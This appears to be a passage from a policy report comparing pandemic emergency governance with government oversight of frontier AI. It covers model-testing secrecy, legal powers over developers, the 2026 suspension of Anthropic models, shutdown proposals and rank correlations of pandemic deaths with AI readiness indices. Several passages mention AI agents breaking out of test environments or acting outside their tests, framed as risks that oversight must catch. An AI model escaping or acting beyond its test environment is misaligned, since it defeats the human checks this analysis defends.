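Some results are worth keeping secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. That argument is much weaker for a report on Chinese propaganda. The administration also withheld information about how the testing system works. It completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). The Information's *Trump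 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

CAISSI's independence then came into question. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

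The case for keeping an AI agency close to political leaders is serious. An agency as short of money and steady leadership as CAISSI can be fully independent and still achieve nothing if nobody powerful listens to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in July that America's system for vetting models had little influence over outcomes. Jade Leung's former role as the British prime minister's AI adviser gave AISI the kind of access CAISSI's supporters want.

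But AISI published a report on its own accident within about a week, so an institute can have access to a leader and still publish. The account of CAISSI's new reporting line comes from two anonymous sources, and no altered finding has come to light. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing one, though, while the centre publishes nothing. Closeness to a leader and secrecy are each defensible in some circumstances, but together they leave people with only the White House's word for what the tests found.

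Few people read technical reports on AI models, so the general public may hardly notice the loss. It matters more to companies deciding whether a model is safe to use, researchers who could find mistakes in the tests, and foreign governments that cannot run their own tests. Many foreigners were already sceptical of American regulation. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 37% across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU. In Canada, only 33% trusted the United States. A Canadian minister who wanted to act on an American warning would find it easier to persuade voters if Canadian scientists could examine the evidence.

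The secret part of the new American system has a similar problem. Under Trump's executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets a classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that this weakens the system's credibility, because nobody outside the agencies involved can catch errors. It proposes having independent research centres that already do classified government work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the testing standards. Officials would still make the final decision.

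This would take extra time, which matters when the government asks developers for no more than 30 days' access before a model goes to its first outside partners. But the research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The public would still have to rely on someone else's account of the results, but not only on that of the agency that set the standard.

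## Do AI agencies have the legal powers that pandemic authorities had?

An agency with good experts and the public's trust still can't act against the people causing a problem if the law gives it no authority over them. Pandemic authorities rarely had this difficulty. Infectious disease laws are old, and in 2020 ministers in many countries already had the power to isolate patients and close businesses. Countries differed more in whether officials knew in advance who would use those powers and when.

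### South Korea's disease law

During the 2015 MERS outbreak, the South Korean government refused for more than two weeks to name the hospitals where people were catching the disease. Patients and visitors kept going to them, and one large hospital in Seoul accounted for nearly half of the country's infections.

Parliament began amending the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act that summer. The new rules let health officials obtain a patient's card payments, phone location and travel records without a court order. Officials also had to publish the places that infected people had visited, so that others who had been there could get tested. Regulators gained a way to approve new tests in an emergency, which is how they approved the first COVID-19 test so quickly.

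South Korea also used a four-level alert system, which set out in advance who was responsible at each level and brought in more of the government with each step up. Officials moved to the second level on 20 January 2020, the day of the first confirmed case, and to the third a week later. On 23 February, as the Shincheonji outbreak grew, they moved to the highest level and the prime minister took charge.

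These powers intruded on privacy. Local authorities published patients' routes in such detail that neighbours could identify some of them, and in March 2020 the national human rights commission objected. After an outbreak in the nightclubs of Itaewon that May, officials obtained a list of about 10,000 people whose phones had been nearby. Several of the clubs were popular with gay men, many of whom feared exposure, so Seoul had to offer anonymous tests to persuade people to come forward.

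### Britain's late lockdown

British ministers had strong powers too. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had widened in 2008, let them restrict the whole population by regulation, as the Court of Appeal later confirmed. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown on the evening of 23 March 2020, but the regulations didn't take effect until 26 March, so the police had no lockdown law to enforce for nearly three days. Most people obeyed anyway. In New Zealand, the High Court later ruled that the first nine days of lockdown had been unlawful for a similar reason, though it thought the restrictions themselves were justified.

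The COVID-19 inquiry concluded in *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025) that Britain's response had been "too little, too late". It estimated that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July, or 48% of the total.

The estimate comes from modelling, and it matches a 2021 study by Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted an epidemic model to England's data on hospital patients, deaths, tests and antibodies, then reran it with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (uncertainty interval 15,900 to 38,400). Even at the top of that interval, the earlier lockdown would have prevented about 10,000 deaths.

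The calculation assumes that people would have obeyed as well a week earlier, when far fewer had died. It also stops in July, so it doesn't show how many of the people saved would have caught the virus and died in the autumn instead. It is still plausible that acting earlier would have saved many lives, because infections were growing very quickly and vaccines were only nine months away.

The inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. The health secretary chaired the first meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, and Johnson did not chair one until 2 March. Officials had planned mainly for influenza and had not agreed when to move from advice to compulsion. Ministers made a similar mistake that autumn, when they rejected a short lockdown in September and had to impose a longer one in November.

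In 2016, British health officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak in Britain of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They proposed, among other actions, a briefing paper on South Korea's MERS outbreak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that officials had repeatedly failed to act on the lessons of such exercises.

A government that has to act quickly needs a legal power, a named person who decides whether to use it, a trigger that forces the decision, and enough rehearsal to find out what doesn't work. South Korea had all four at the start of 2020. Britain had the power, but it had no clear trigger, its decision-maker was absent for the first month, and it had mostly ignored the lessons of its rehearsals.

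### Powers over AI developers

Many governments don't even have the legal powers over AI that authorities had during the pandemic. The table covers national, EU and California law as of early December 2026.

| Place | Demand information | Demand access to a model | Delay or withdraw a model | Fine a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market, but does not approve releases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
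| China | Yes | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes; many public services need an assessment before launch | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Can inspect premises and records, but has no clear power to test a model | Can order a company to stop breaking the law | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
| United States | Only for particular purposes, such as consumer protection | No; testing is voluntary | No general safety power, but export controls can block foreign access | California: up to $1 million per violation; federal: mostly for breaking an earlier order |
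| UK | Only under other laws, such as data protection | No | No power aimed at frontier models | Only under other laws |

The EU has the broadest powers written for general-purpose models. If a company's documents don't show whether it is following the rules, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. A developer with worldwide sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, including for refusing access.

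These powers have gaps. A developer does not need permission to release a model in the EU, and the Commission probably has no authority over a model that a company uses only inside its own offices in California. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has sent formal questions to companies, but by early December there was no public sign that it had ordered anyone to withdraw a model.

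South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for the largest models begin at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies with models above that threshold must assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry. But the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is about $20,000, which a company with annual sales of $10 billion takes in about every minute.

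South Korea gave its disease investigators some of the strongest powers in the democratic world after a deadly outbreak. Its parliament wrote the AI law before any comparable disaster involving AI, and partly to help the country's AI industry grow. The country's pandemic record is therefore a poor guide to its present authority over AI developers, though it suggests that parliament could strengthen the law quickly after a bad experience.

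Chinese regulators can stop a product before its launch. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But much of the assessment concerns political content, so a model could pass easily even if it were good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

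### How Britain lost access

In 2026, AISI's access to new models came to depend on the White House as well as on developers' goodwill.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department that cited national security. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

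The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). AISI had been without the models for nearly three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence note that AISI was previously one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos before release. It had earned that access through its technical reputation, but the US government could still cut it off.

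In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the latest models, a decision companies had previously made. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases, according to ChinaTechNews' republication of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Coleman and Lawrence call the result a "de facto licensing regime". Unlike an ordinary licensing system, it had no published criteria that a company or foreign government could use to predict a decision.

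The second interruption came in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the request and that Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

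That aim is reasonable, because if a model can find unknown flaws in government software, the government should be able to fix them first. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing at the same time, and companies were releasing models quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had launched three more on 22 September, two days before the request became public (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI can still examine a model after its release, but by then it is too late to get a fault fixed before customers find it.

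On 11 October, 17 days after news of the request broke, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The reversal left Britain with the same voluntary access as before, which the White House could interrupt again.

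### Would a British law have helped?

A law requiring developers to give AISI access would probably not have helped in June. Anthropic would have faced an American order to withhold its models and a British order to provide access to them. It would almost certainly have obeyed the American order, because its headquarters, staff and most of its computers are in the United States. The EU would have had the same problem, despite its stronger powers and larger market.

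A British legal duty might have given the companies a reason to decline the White House's September request. They could have told American officials that they had to obey British law if they wanted to sell their models in Britain. The administration could then have issued an export order instead, but officials might have hesitated to take that more serious step against an ally.

British ministers have resisted such a law for years. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A year later, an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, the medicines regulator would judge an AI tool for diagnosing cancer, and the financial regulator one that approves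 loans.

That works well for a tool with one purpose, because the regulator already understands the setting, but badly for a general-purpose model that escapes from a developer's test before anybody has bought it. Such a model has no point of use and no obvious regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that Britain has many regulators with some responsibility for AI but no single body to coordinate them.

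The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, stop their deployment or control how companies use them internally. The MPs also note that AISI and a developer might disagree about whether a model is safe. At present the developer would win, because AISI can only advise. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie makes the same objection to relying on AISI for protection.

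However, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that AISI would lose its status as a trusted, independent technical body if it became a regulator. Developers tell AISI about weaknesses partly because it cannot punish them. Parliament could avoid most of this problem by giving the powers to a separate regulator, which would order access and decide how to act on the results, while AISI ran the tests. Companies might still share less, since they would know that the regulator would see the findings. But that risk seems worth taking, because developers' candour is of little use if the government finds a dangerous model and cannot stop its release.

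The government has shifted its position but has not promised such powers. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee's chair in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for international agreement, including checks by independent experts. He told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies, in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, but did not announce a duty to accept that help.

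### Borrowing powers from other laws

Governments without an AI law can use laws written for other purposes. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month while it changed its privacy practices. In 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app, and the suspension lasted more than two months. Both regulators acted faster than a parliament could have passed an AI law, but they could intervene only because the products handled personal data.

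The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is now doing something similar with consumer protection law. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models' design (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

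The United States can compel some answers from developers through the FTC, even though CAISI cannot. The FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company promises customers that it tests every agent before release and then skips the tests, the FTC has a fairly clear case for deception. It has a harder case against a company that promised nothing, or whose agent harmed a stranger instead of a customer. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It could fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019 because the company had broken a 2012 order.

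An investigation that began in the summer and was still collecting testimony in late October is also too slow for an emergency. It may improve later practices, but it would not stop an AI agent that was already breaking into hospitals.

Courts can also block officials from using an existing law for a new purpose. In September 2020, the CDC used a 1944 law on the spread of disease to ban many evictions across the United States, arguing that homeless people were more likely to catch and pass on the virus. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021 because Congress had not clearly authorised it. A president who used a trade or consumer law to shut down an AI model could lose in court for the same reason, possibly during the crisis that prompted the shutdown.

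### Switching a model off

The shutdown in June showed that a developer can switch off a leading closed model for all its customers within about a day. It also showed that a loosely written order can do much more than officials intend, since an order about foreigners ended up cutting off Americans. In its guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If companies adopt them, a future order could be narrower.

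A shutdown order would not work on an open-weight model, because people already have copies. Even shutting down a closed model could do harm if hospitals or cyber defenders depended on it. Officials would need to know who was using the model and what they could use instead, just as ministers closing schools in 2020 had to arrange places for nurses' children.

California may become the first American state to write a shutdown power into law. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals from a panel of experts, described in Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. The proposals are not yet law, but Xavier Becerra, who takes over as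 governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The proposals still lack much of what South Korea had in 2020. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for company risk managers, compares California's plan with proposals in Congress. Its main criticism is that the plans assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't settle what evidence would justify a shutdown, who would order it or whether the procedure works.

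It is hard to define a good trigger for government action on AI. South Korea could raise its alert level when it confirmed a case, because a laboratory test gave a fairly clear result. A test of an AI model can be ambiguous, as AISI found when it investigated its own accident. If officials can respond only with a total shutdown, they will be tempted to wait for certainty, as British ministers did in March 2020.

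Graded steps would make it easier for a government to decide early. After a first warning sign, such as an agent acting outside its test, it could require the developer to hand over its records within a day. After a second, it could limit the model to a few approved users, and it would order a shutdown only on evidence of continuing harm. Each order could expire after a few weeks unless the government renewed it in public. The COVID-19 inquiry recommended time limits and regular reports to Parliament for emergency powers, partly because ministers had made many of the pandemic's rules with little scrutiny.

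### Who would decide?

In a British AI emergency, COBR would probably meet, as it does for floods and terrorist attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre would lead on a cyberattack, and AISI would advise on the model. On 30 November, Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. This puts the prime minister in charge from the start, unlike in February 2020. But the committee will promote AI's benefits as well as manage its risks, and the announcement did not specify who would lead in an emergency.

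As a last resort, ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30. Ministers chose not to use the act even during the pandemic. It might let them order a British data centre to shut down, but not a frontier model running in Virginia or Texas, so they would also need contacts in the US government.

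It would be hard to identify a single official in charge of AI in the United States. In 2026, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models, the National Cyber Director asked companies to withhold other models from Britain, and the director of the National Security Agency was responsible for deciding which models were dangerous enough for special treatment. In October, President Trump created an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Within a week, the task force told developers that they must report security incidents. Having several officials who can act on AI is better than having none, but they could give a company conflicting instructions.

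China already has a national plan for AI crises, which is weak evidence that it would handle one well. A plan names the people responsible and gives them something to practise, but Britain's pandemic plan in 2020 was for influenza, and its officials found it of little use against a coronavirus.

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran an exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. It ran a second that September and used both to write a guide to sharing information, published in January 2025. The guide relies on voluntary cooperation. Both exercises took place before AI agents began breaking out of test environments and before the administration reorganised much of the government's work on AI.

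Britain ran its largest ever pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, with ministers and officials from across the country. It does not seem to have announced anything similar for AI. In late November 2026, a cyberattack that the government suspects used AI hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham ordered an investigation and reviews of every department's defences. The government is passing a bill that will require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It does not yet cover government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

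Even a one-day exercise can be useful. Officials could work through an imaginary case in which AISI finds, on a Friday evening, that a newly released model is attacking hospitals, and the developer disputes this. They would have to find the right telephone numbers, agree who could give an order and check whether a foreign company had to obey it. A similar exercise in Australia might have revealed that an urgent warning from OpenAI could go unread in a public inbox.

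## Do pandemic rankings carry over to AI?

South Korea and New Zealand have a reputation for handling the pandemic well, and the United States and Britain for handling it badly. If competence carries over, these reputations should be some guide to which governments will oversee AI well. A first check is whether countries ranked similarly from one part of the pandemic to the next. If a government was good at closing borders but slow to vaccinate, there is less reason to expect its competence to extend to AI.

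### Rankings within the pandemic

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same countries. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Researchers who rank countries by excess mortality over the same period get nearly the same order. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* compared its estimates with those of WHO, IHME and *The Economist*, and every pair had a rank correlation of at least 0.98. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2022), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, calculated expected deaths for 33 high-income countries in 66 ways, one for each run of consecutive baseline years between 2009 and 2019. Sweden's estimate for 2020 and 2021 ranged from 12.5% fewer deaths than expected to 4.2% more. But the United States had the highest excess in 49 of the 66 versions, and South Korea had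 the lowest in 58.

The ranking changes much more from year to year. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* gives annual excess deaths for 34 places, counting the parts of the UK separately. These are some of the places whose ranks changed most between 2020 and 2022. The author calculated the ranks from the study's figures.

| Place | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020 | Rank in 2020 (1 = fewest) | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2022 | Rank in 2022 |
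|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 6 | 6 | 125 | 27 |
| Estonia | 18 | 7 | 119 | 26 |
| Latvia | 38 | 12 | 150 | 31 |
| England and Wales | 119 | 24 | 64 | Joint 6 |
| Belgium | 153 | 30 | 70 | 10 |

Death rates in Finland and Belgium shifted relative to each other between 2020 and 2022 without a drastic change in either government's competence. Belgium had lost many of its frailest people in 2020. Finland had kept most of its people uninfected until they were vaccinated, and many of them then caught the virus in 2022. Over the five years to 2024, Finland still had fewer excess deaths per head than Belgium, so anyone judging the two governments by a single year could easily rank them in the wrong order.

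Some countries' results also reversed suddenly within the first year. Slovakia, Czechia and Poland came through the spring of 2020 with few deaths. Between mid-September 2020 and mid-February 2021, deaths in all three were more than 40% above the expected level, according to *Lessons learned and lessons missed*.

Countries ranked very differently on vaccination. Britain began on 8 December 2020, the United States six days later and Israel on 19 December. New Zealand, Australia and South Korea did not begin until the second half of February 2021. By the end of that month, about half of Israelis and 30% of people in Britain had received a first dose, compared with fewer than 1% of South Koreans. In a group of twelve rich countries (listed in the worked example below), the ones that started first were mostly the ones that had more deaths. The correlation between an early start and low excess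 mortality is about −0.7, by the author's own calculation.

That figure makes transfer between pandemic tasks look worse than it probably was. Countries with few infections had less reason to hurry, and Australia's prime minister said that vaccination was not a race. Vaccination also involved more than one task. South Korea was late to buy vaccines but very good at giving them, and it caught up quickly once it had enough doses. By the end of 2021, more than 80% of its people had received two, compared with a little over 60% of Americans.

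Bloomberg's Covid Resilience Ranking scored 53 economies, each worth more than $200 billion before the pandemic, on about a dozen measures, including deaths, vaccination, freedom of movement and economic growth. It averaged each economy's scores every month (Bloomberg's *Methodology*). New Zealand came first when the ranking began in November 2020. The United States came first in June 2021, when Bloomberg added two measures of how far travel had recovered, according to Greek City Times, which republished the results. By September, Ireland led, having had the world's worst outbreak at the start of the year (Bloomberg's *The Best and Worst Places to Be*).

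New Zealand and the United States both fell in the ranking within months of leading it. BusinessWorld's *Only 7 countries proved to be pandemic MVPs*, a review of the ranking's first year, listed the economies that had never dropped below 26th place: Norway, Denmark, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland. Most of them had never come first. The review credited their wealth, health systems and social cohesion.

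A few governments therefore did reasonably well at everything, which is some evidence for general competence. For most of the others, success at one pandemic task was a poor guide to success at the next, even though the tasks involved the same virus, the same health ministry and often the same ministers, none of which carry over to AI.

### What AI readiness indices measure

An AI readiness index ranks countries by how prepared their governments or economies are for AI. Two of the best known come from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

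Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced the 2025 edition of the Oxford index, which ranks 195 countries on 69 indicators. Earlier editions asked how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one asks, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" It has six parts, called pillars:

- policy capacity, such as having an AI strategy and the money to carry it out;
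- AI infrastructure, meaning computing power, networks and data;
- governance, meaning principles and rules for using AI;
- public sector adoption;
- development and diffusion, which covers the size of the AI industry, skilled workers and the spread of AI through the economy;
- resilience, which covers preparation for AI's effects on jobs, society, the environment and national security.

The published totals fit weights of 10%, 25%, 15%, 15%, 25% and 10%, in that order, which exactly reproduce the American score of 88.36 and the British score of 77.75. Governance and resilience, the two pillars closest to AI oversight, therefore make up about a quarter of the score, while infrastructure and the AI industry make up half.

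Even that quarter only partly covers the work of AISI and the EU AI Office. A government can score well on governance by publishing ethical principles for its own departments, but those principles would not help it find out whether a new frontier model can attack a hospital.

Some countries' ranks changed a lot between editions. China rose from 23rd to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th. Changes that large in one year are partly due to the new question and method. Iida and colleagues also replaced the version they published in December 2025 because it contained incorrect scores and ranks. They think China's rank is still too low because outsiders have trouble finding out what its government is doing.

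The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is meant to measure how ready an economy is to adopt AI. It scores 174 countries from 0 to 1, mostly on data available in 2023. Each score is the simple average of four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Many of the indicators, such as fixed telephone lines, reliable post, science graduates and low tariffs, describe a modern economy in general.

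The regulation part contains no measure of AI law, although it sounds relevant to oversight. It combines a business survey on how well the legal system adapts to digital companies with general ratings of government effectiveness and citizens' voice. The IMF acknowledges in its slides that this part relies mainly on perception surveys and does not account for a country's actual laws. The IMF also advises against using the index to rank countries, though newspapers did so as soon as it came out.

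Neither index, then, measures AI oversight well. They are still worth comparing with pandemic results, because a government's general competence should affect both its index scores and its pandemic results to some degree.

### A worked example with twelve countries

The twelve countries below are high-income, have reliable death records and appear in both AI indices. The excess death figures are the average of the 66 estimates by Levitt and colleagues for 2020 and 2021, as a percentage of expected deaths. The Oxford ranks compare these twelve countries only. The IMF scores come from Fox News for nine countries, NDTV for Denmark, The Khmer Today's *IMF* (2024) for South Korea and Khan Global Studies, an exam-preparation site, for Britain. Countries with the same IMF score share the average of the places they occupy.

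**Author's own calculation**

| Country | Excess deaths | Death rank (1 = fewest) | Oxford rank | d² | IMF score | IMF rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −13.5% | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.73 | 10.5 | 90.25 |
| Australia | −9.7% | 2 | 6 | 16 | 0.73 | 10.5 | 72.25 |
| New Zealand | −9.1% | 3 | 12 | 81 | 0.75 | 7 | 16 |
| Denmark | −7.6% | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0.78 | 1 | 9 |
| Sweden | −6.7% | 5 | 11 | 36 | 0.75 | 7 | 4 |
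| Finland | −5.3% | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0.76 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Israel | −1.5% | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.73 | 10.5 | 12.25 |
| Germany | 1.0% | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| Estonia | 1.7% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.76 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Netherlands | 2.5% | 10 | 3 | 49 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 56.25 |
| UK | 4.2% | 11 | 2 | 81 | 0.73 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| United States | 16.6% | 12 | 1 | 121 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 90.25 |
| Total | | | | 422 | | | 374 |

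Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. The result is 1 − (6 × 422)/(12 × 143), or −0.48, for the Oxford index and 1 − (6 × 374)/(12 × 143), or −0.31, for the IMF index. Correcting for tied scores would change the IMF figure to −0.35. On both indices, countries that lost fewer people in the pandemic tended to rank lower on AI.

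These data don't show that a good pandemic response makes a country worse at AI. With twelve countries, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.59 to pass the usual significance test. A rough 95% interval for the Oxford figure runs from −0.8 to 0.2, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, a weak positive one or none.

The correlation with the Oxford index also depends heavily on a few countries. It is −0.32 without the United States and −0.09 without both the United States and Britain.

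Ranks can also make small differences look important. Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany rank 3rd to 6th in the world on the Oxford index, but less than one point out of 100 separates them. All twelve countries fall between 0.73 and 0.78 on the IMF index.

The death figures favor countries where death rates were already falling quickly, because Levitt and colleagues averaged mortality in earlier years without projecting its trend. Death rates in South Korea fell by far more in the decade before the pandemic than those in the United States, so the South Korean figure of −13.5% does not mean that the government's COVID-19 measures prevented that many deaths. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* allows for the trend but leaves out South Korea. Using its excess deaths for 2020 to 2024, the correlation with the Oxford index is −0.64 for the other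 eleven countries (with England and Wales standing in for Britain). That correlation is statistically significant, but it is one of several comparisons, and the result changes completely when more countries are tested.

### Size and wealth

The author repeated the calculation with other countries and other measures.

| What is compared | Countries | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low excess deaths and Oxford rank | 12 | −0.48 |
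| Low excess deaths and the Oxford resilience pillar | 12 | 0.02 |
| Large population and Oxford rank | 12 | 0.84 |
| Oxford rank and IMF rank | 12 | 0.04 |
| Low excess deaths and Oxford rank | All 33 studied by Levitt and colleagues | 0.34 |
| Low excess deaths and Oxford rank | 23 of those 33, without Chile and nine former communist countries | −0.07 |

Ranking the twelve countries by population nearly reproduces the Oxford index, because big countries have more data centres, AI companies and researchers, which account for much of the score. New Zealand scores 49 for development and diffusion and the United States 88, but New Zealand has about 5 million people, and no civil service reform would give it an AI industry like California's. The index therefore correlates negatively with pandemic results mostly because several small or remote countries had few deaths, while the two with the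 most deaths, the United States and Britain, are large.

The IMF index depends much less on size, which helps explain why the two indices rank these twelve countries in unrelated orders. Since these two measures of AI readiness disagree, a pandemic ranking is unlikely to match both.

Adding the other 21 countries turns the correlation between a good pandemic record and AI readiness positive, at 0.34, just short of statistical significance. Without the United States it would be 0.47. The correlation is positive because Chile and the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe tended to have more deaths and lower AI scores than the 23 richer countries. Among those 23, the relationship disappears.

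When Jang and colleagues split their countries by level of development, the GHS Index no longer predicted deaths. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* found a rank correlation of −0.69 between GDP per head and age-adjusted excess mortality, but greater wealth was clearly associated with fewer deaths only in the poorer half of its countries. Wealth also raises AI scores, because rich countries can afford computers, universities and well-paid officials. Pandemic results and AI scores could therefore be correlated across rich and poor countries together even if no skill had carried over.

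A country's AI score partly reflects conditions that predate any recent government. In a World Bank working paper, *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) tested 67 historical, political and economic variables as predictors of the IMF index. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the best predictors. Countries with frequent coups and revolutions tended to have lower scores.

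Mandon may also have produced the best statistical evidence that pandemic rankings carry over to AI. He looked for countries that scored higher on the IMF index than the sophistication of their exports and research would predict. Among the high-income countries he found, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Denmark, Finland and Norway all had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021 by the estimates of Levitt and colleagues, but the Netherlands did not.

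That overlap is hard to dismiss, because adjusting for the economy removes some of the effect of wealth. It fits the idea that well-run states do somewhat better at most things. But the IMF index includes government effectiveness as an indicator, so well-run states score higher partly by definition. These countries are also unusually good at preparing to adopt AI, which does not require testing a model or confronting its developer.

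### Four countries in both tests

The United States ranks last of the twelve countries on deaths and first on the Oxford index, but its pandemic and AI records have much in common. In 2020 its vaccine companies did far better than its public health agency, and in 2026 its AI companies are far stronger than the federal centre that tests their models. The Oxford index mostly reflects the strength of the companies, and on governance the United States ranks ninth of the twelve.

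Britain's record also looks more consistent across the pandemic and AI than its rankings suggest, because both its strengths and its weaknesses seem to carry over. Its best pandemic work came from specialist teams with a clear job, such as the RECOVERY trial and the Vaccine Taskforce, and AISI is another such team. Its worst failures were in deciding and acting, and ministers still lack the legal power to keep a dangerous AI model off the market.

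South Korea best supports the view that pandemic performance carries over to AI. It ranks best on deaths, was one of Bloomberg's consistent seven and is 5th in the world on the Oxford index. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, just over three weeks after the president declared martial law and lawmakers voted to overturn it, so legislators could evidently still work during a political crisis. But the government's powers and staff for AI oversight are modest compared with those of its disease agency, and the country's good AI scores owe more to its chip makers, engineers and fast networks than to its work on disease control.

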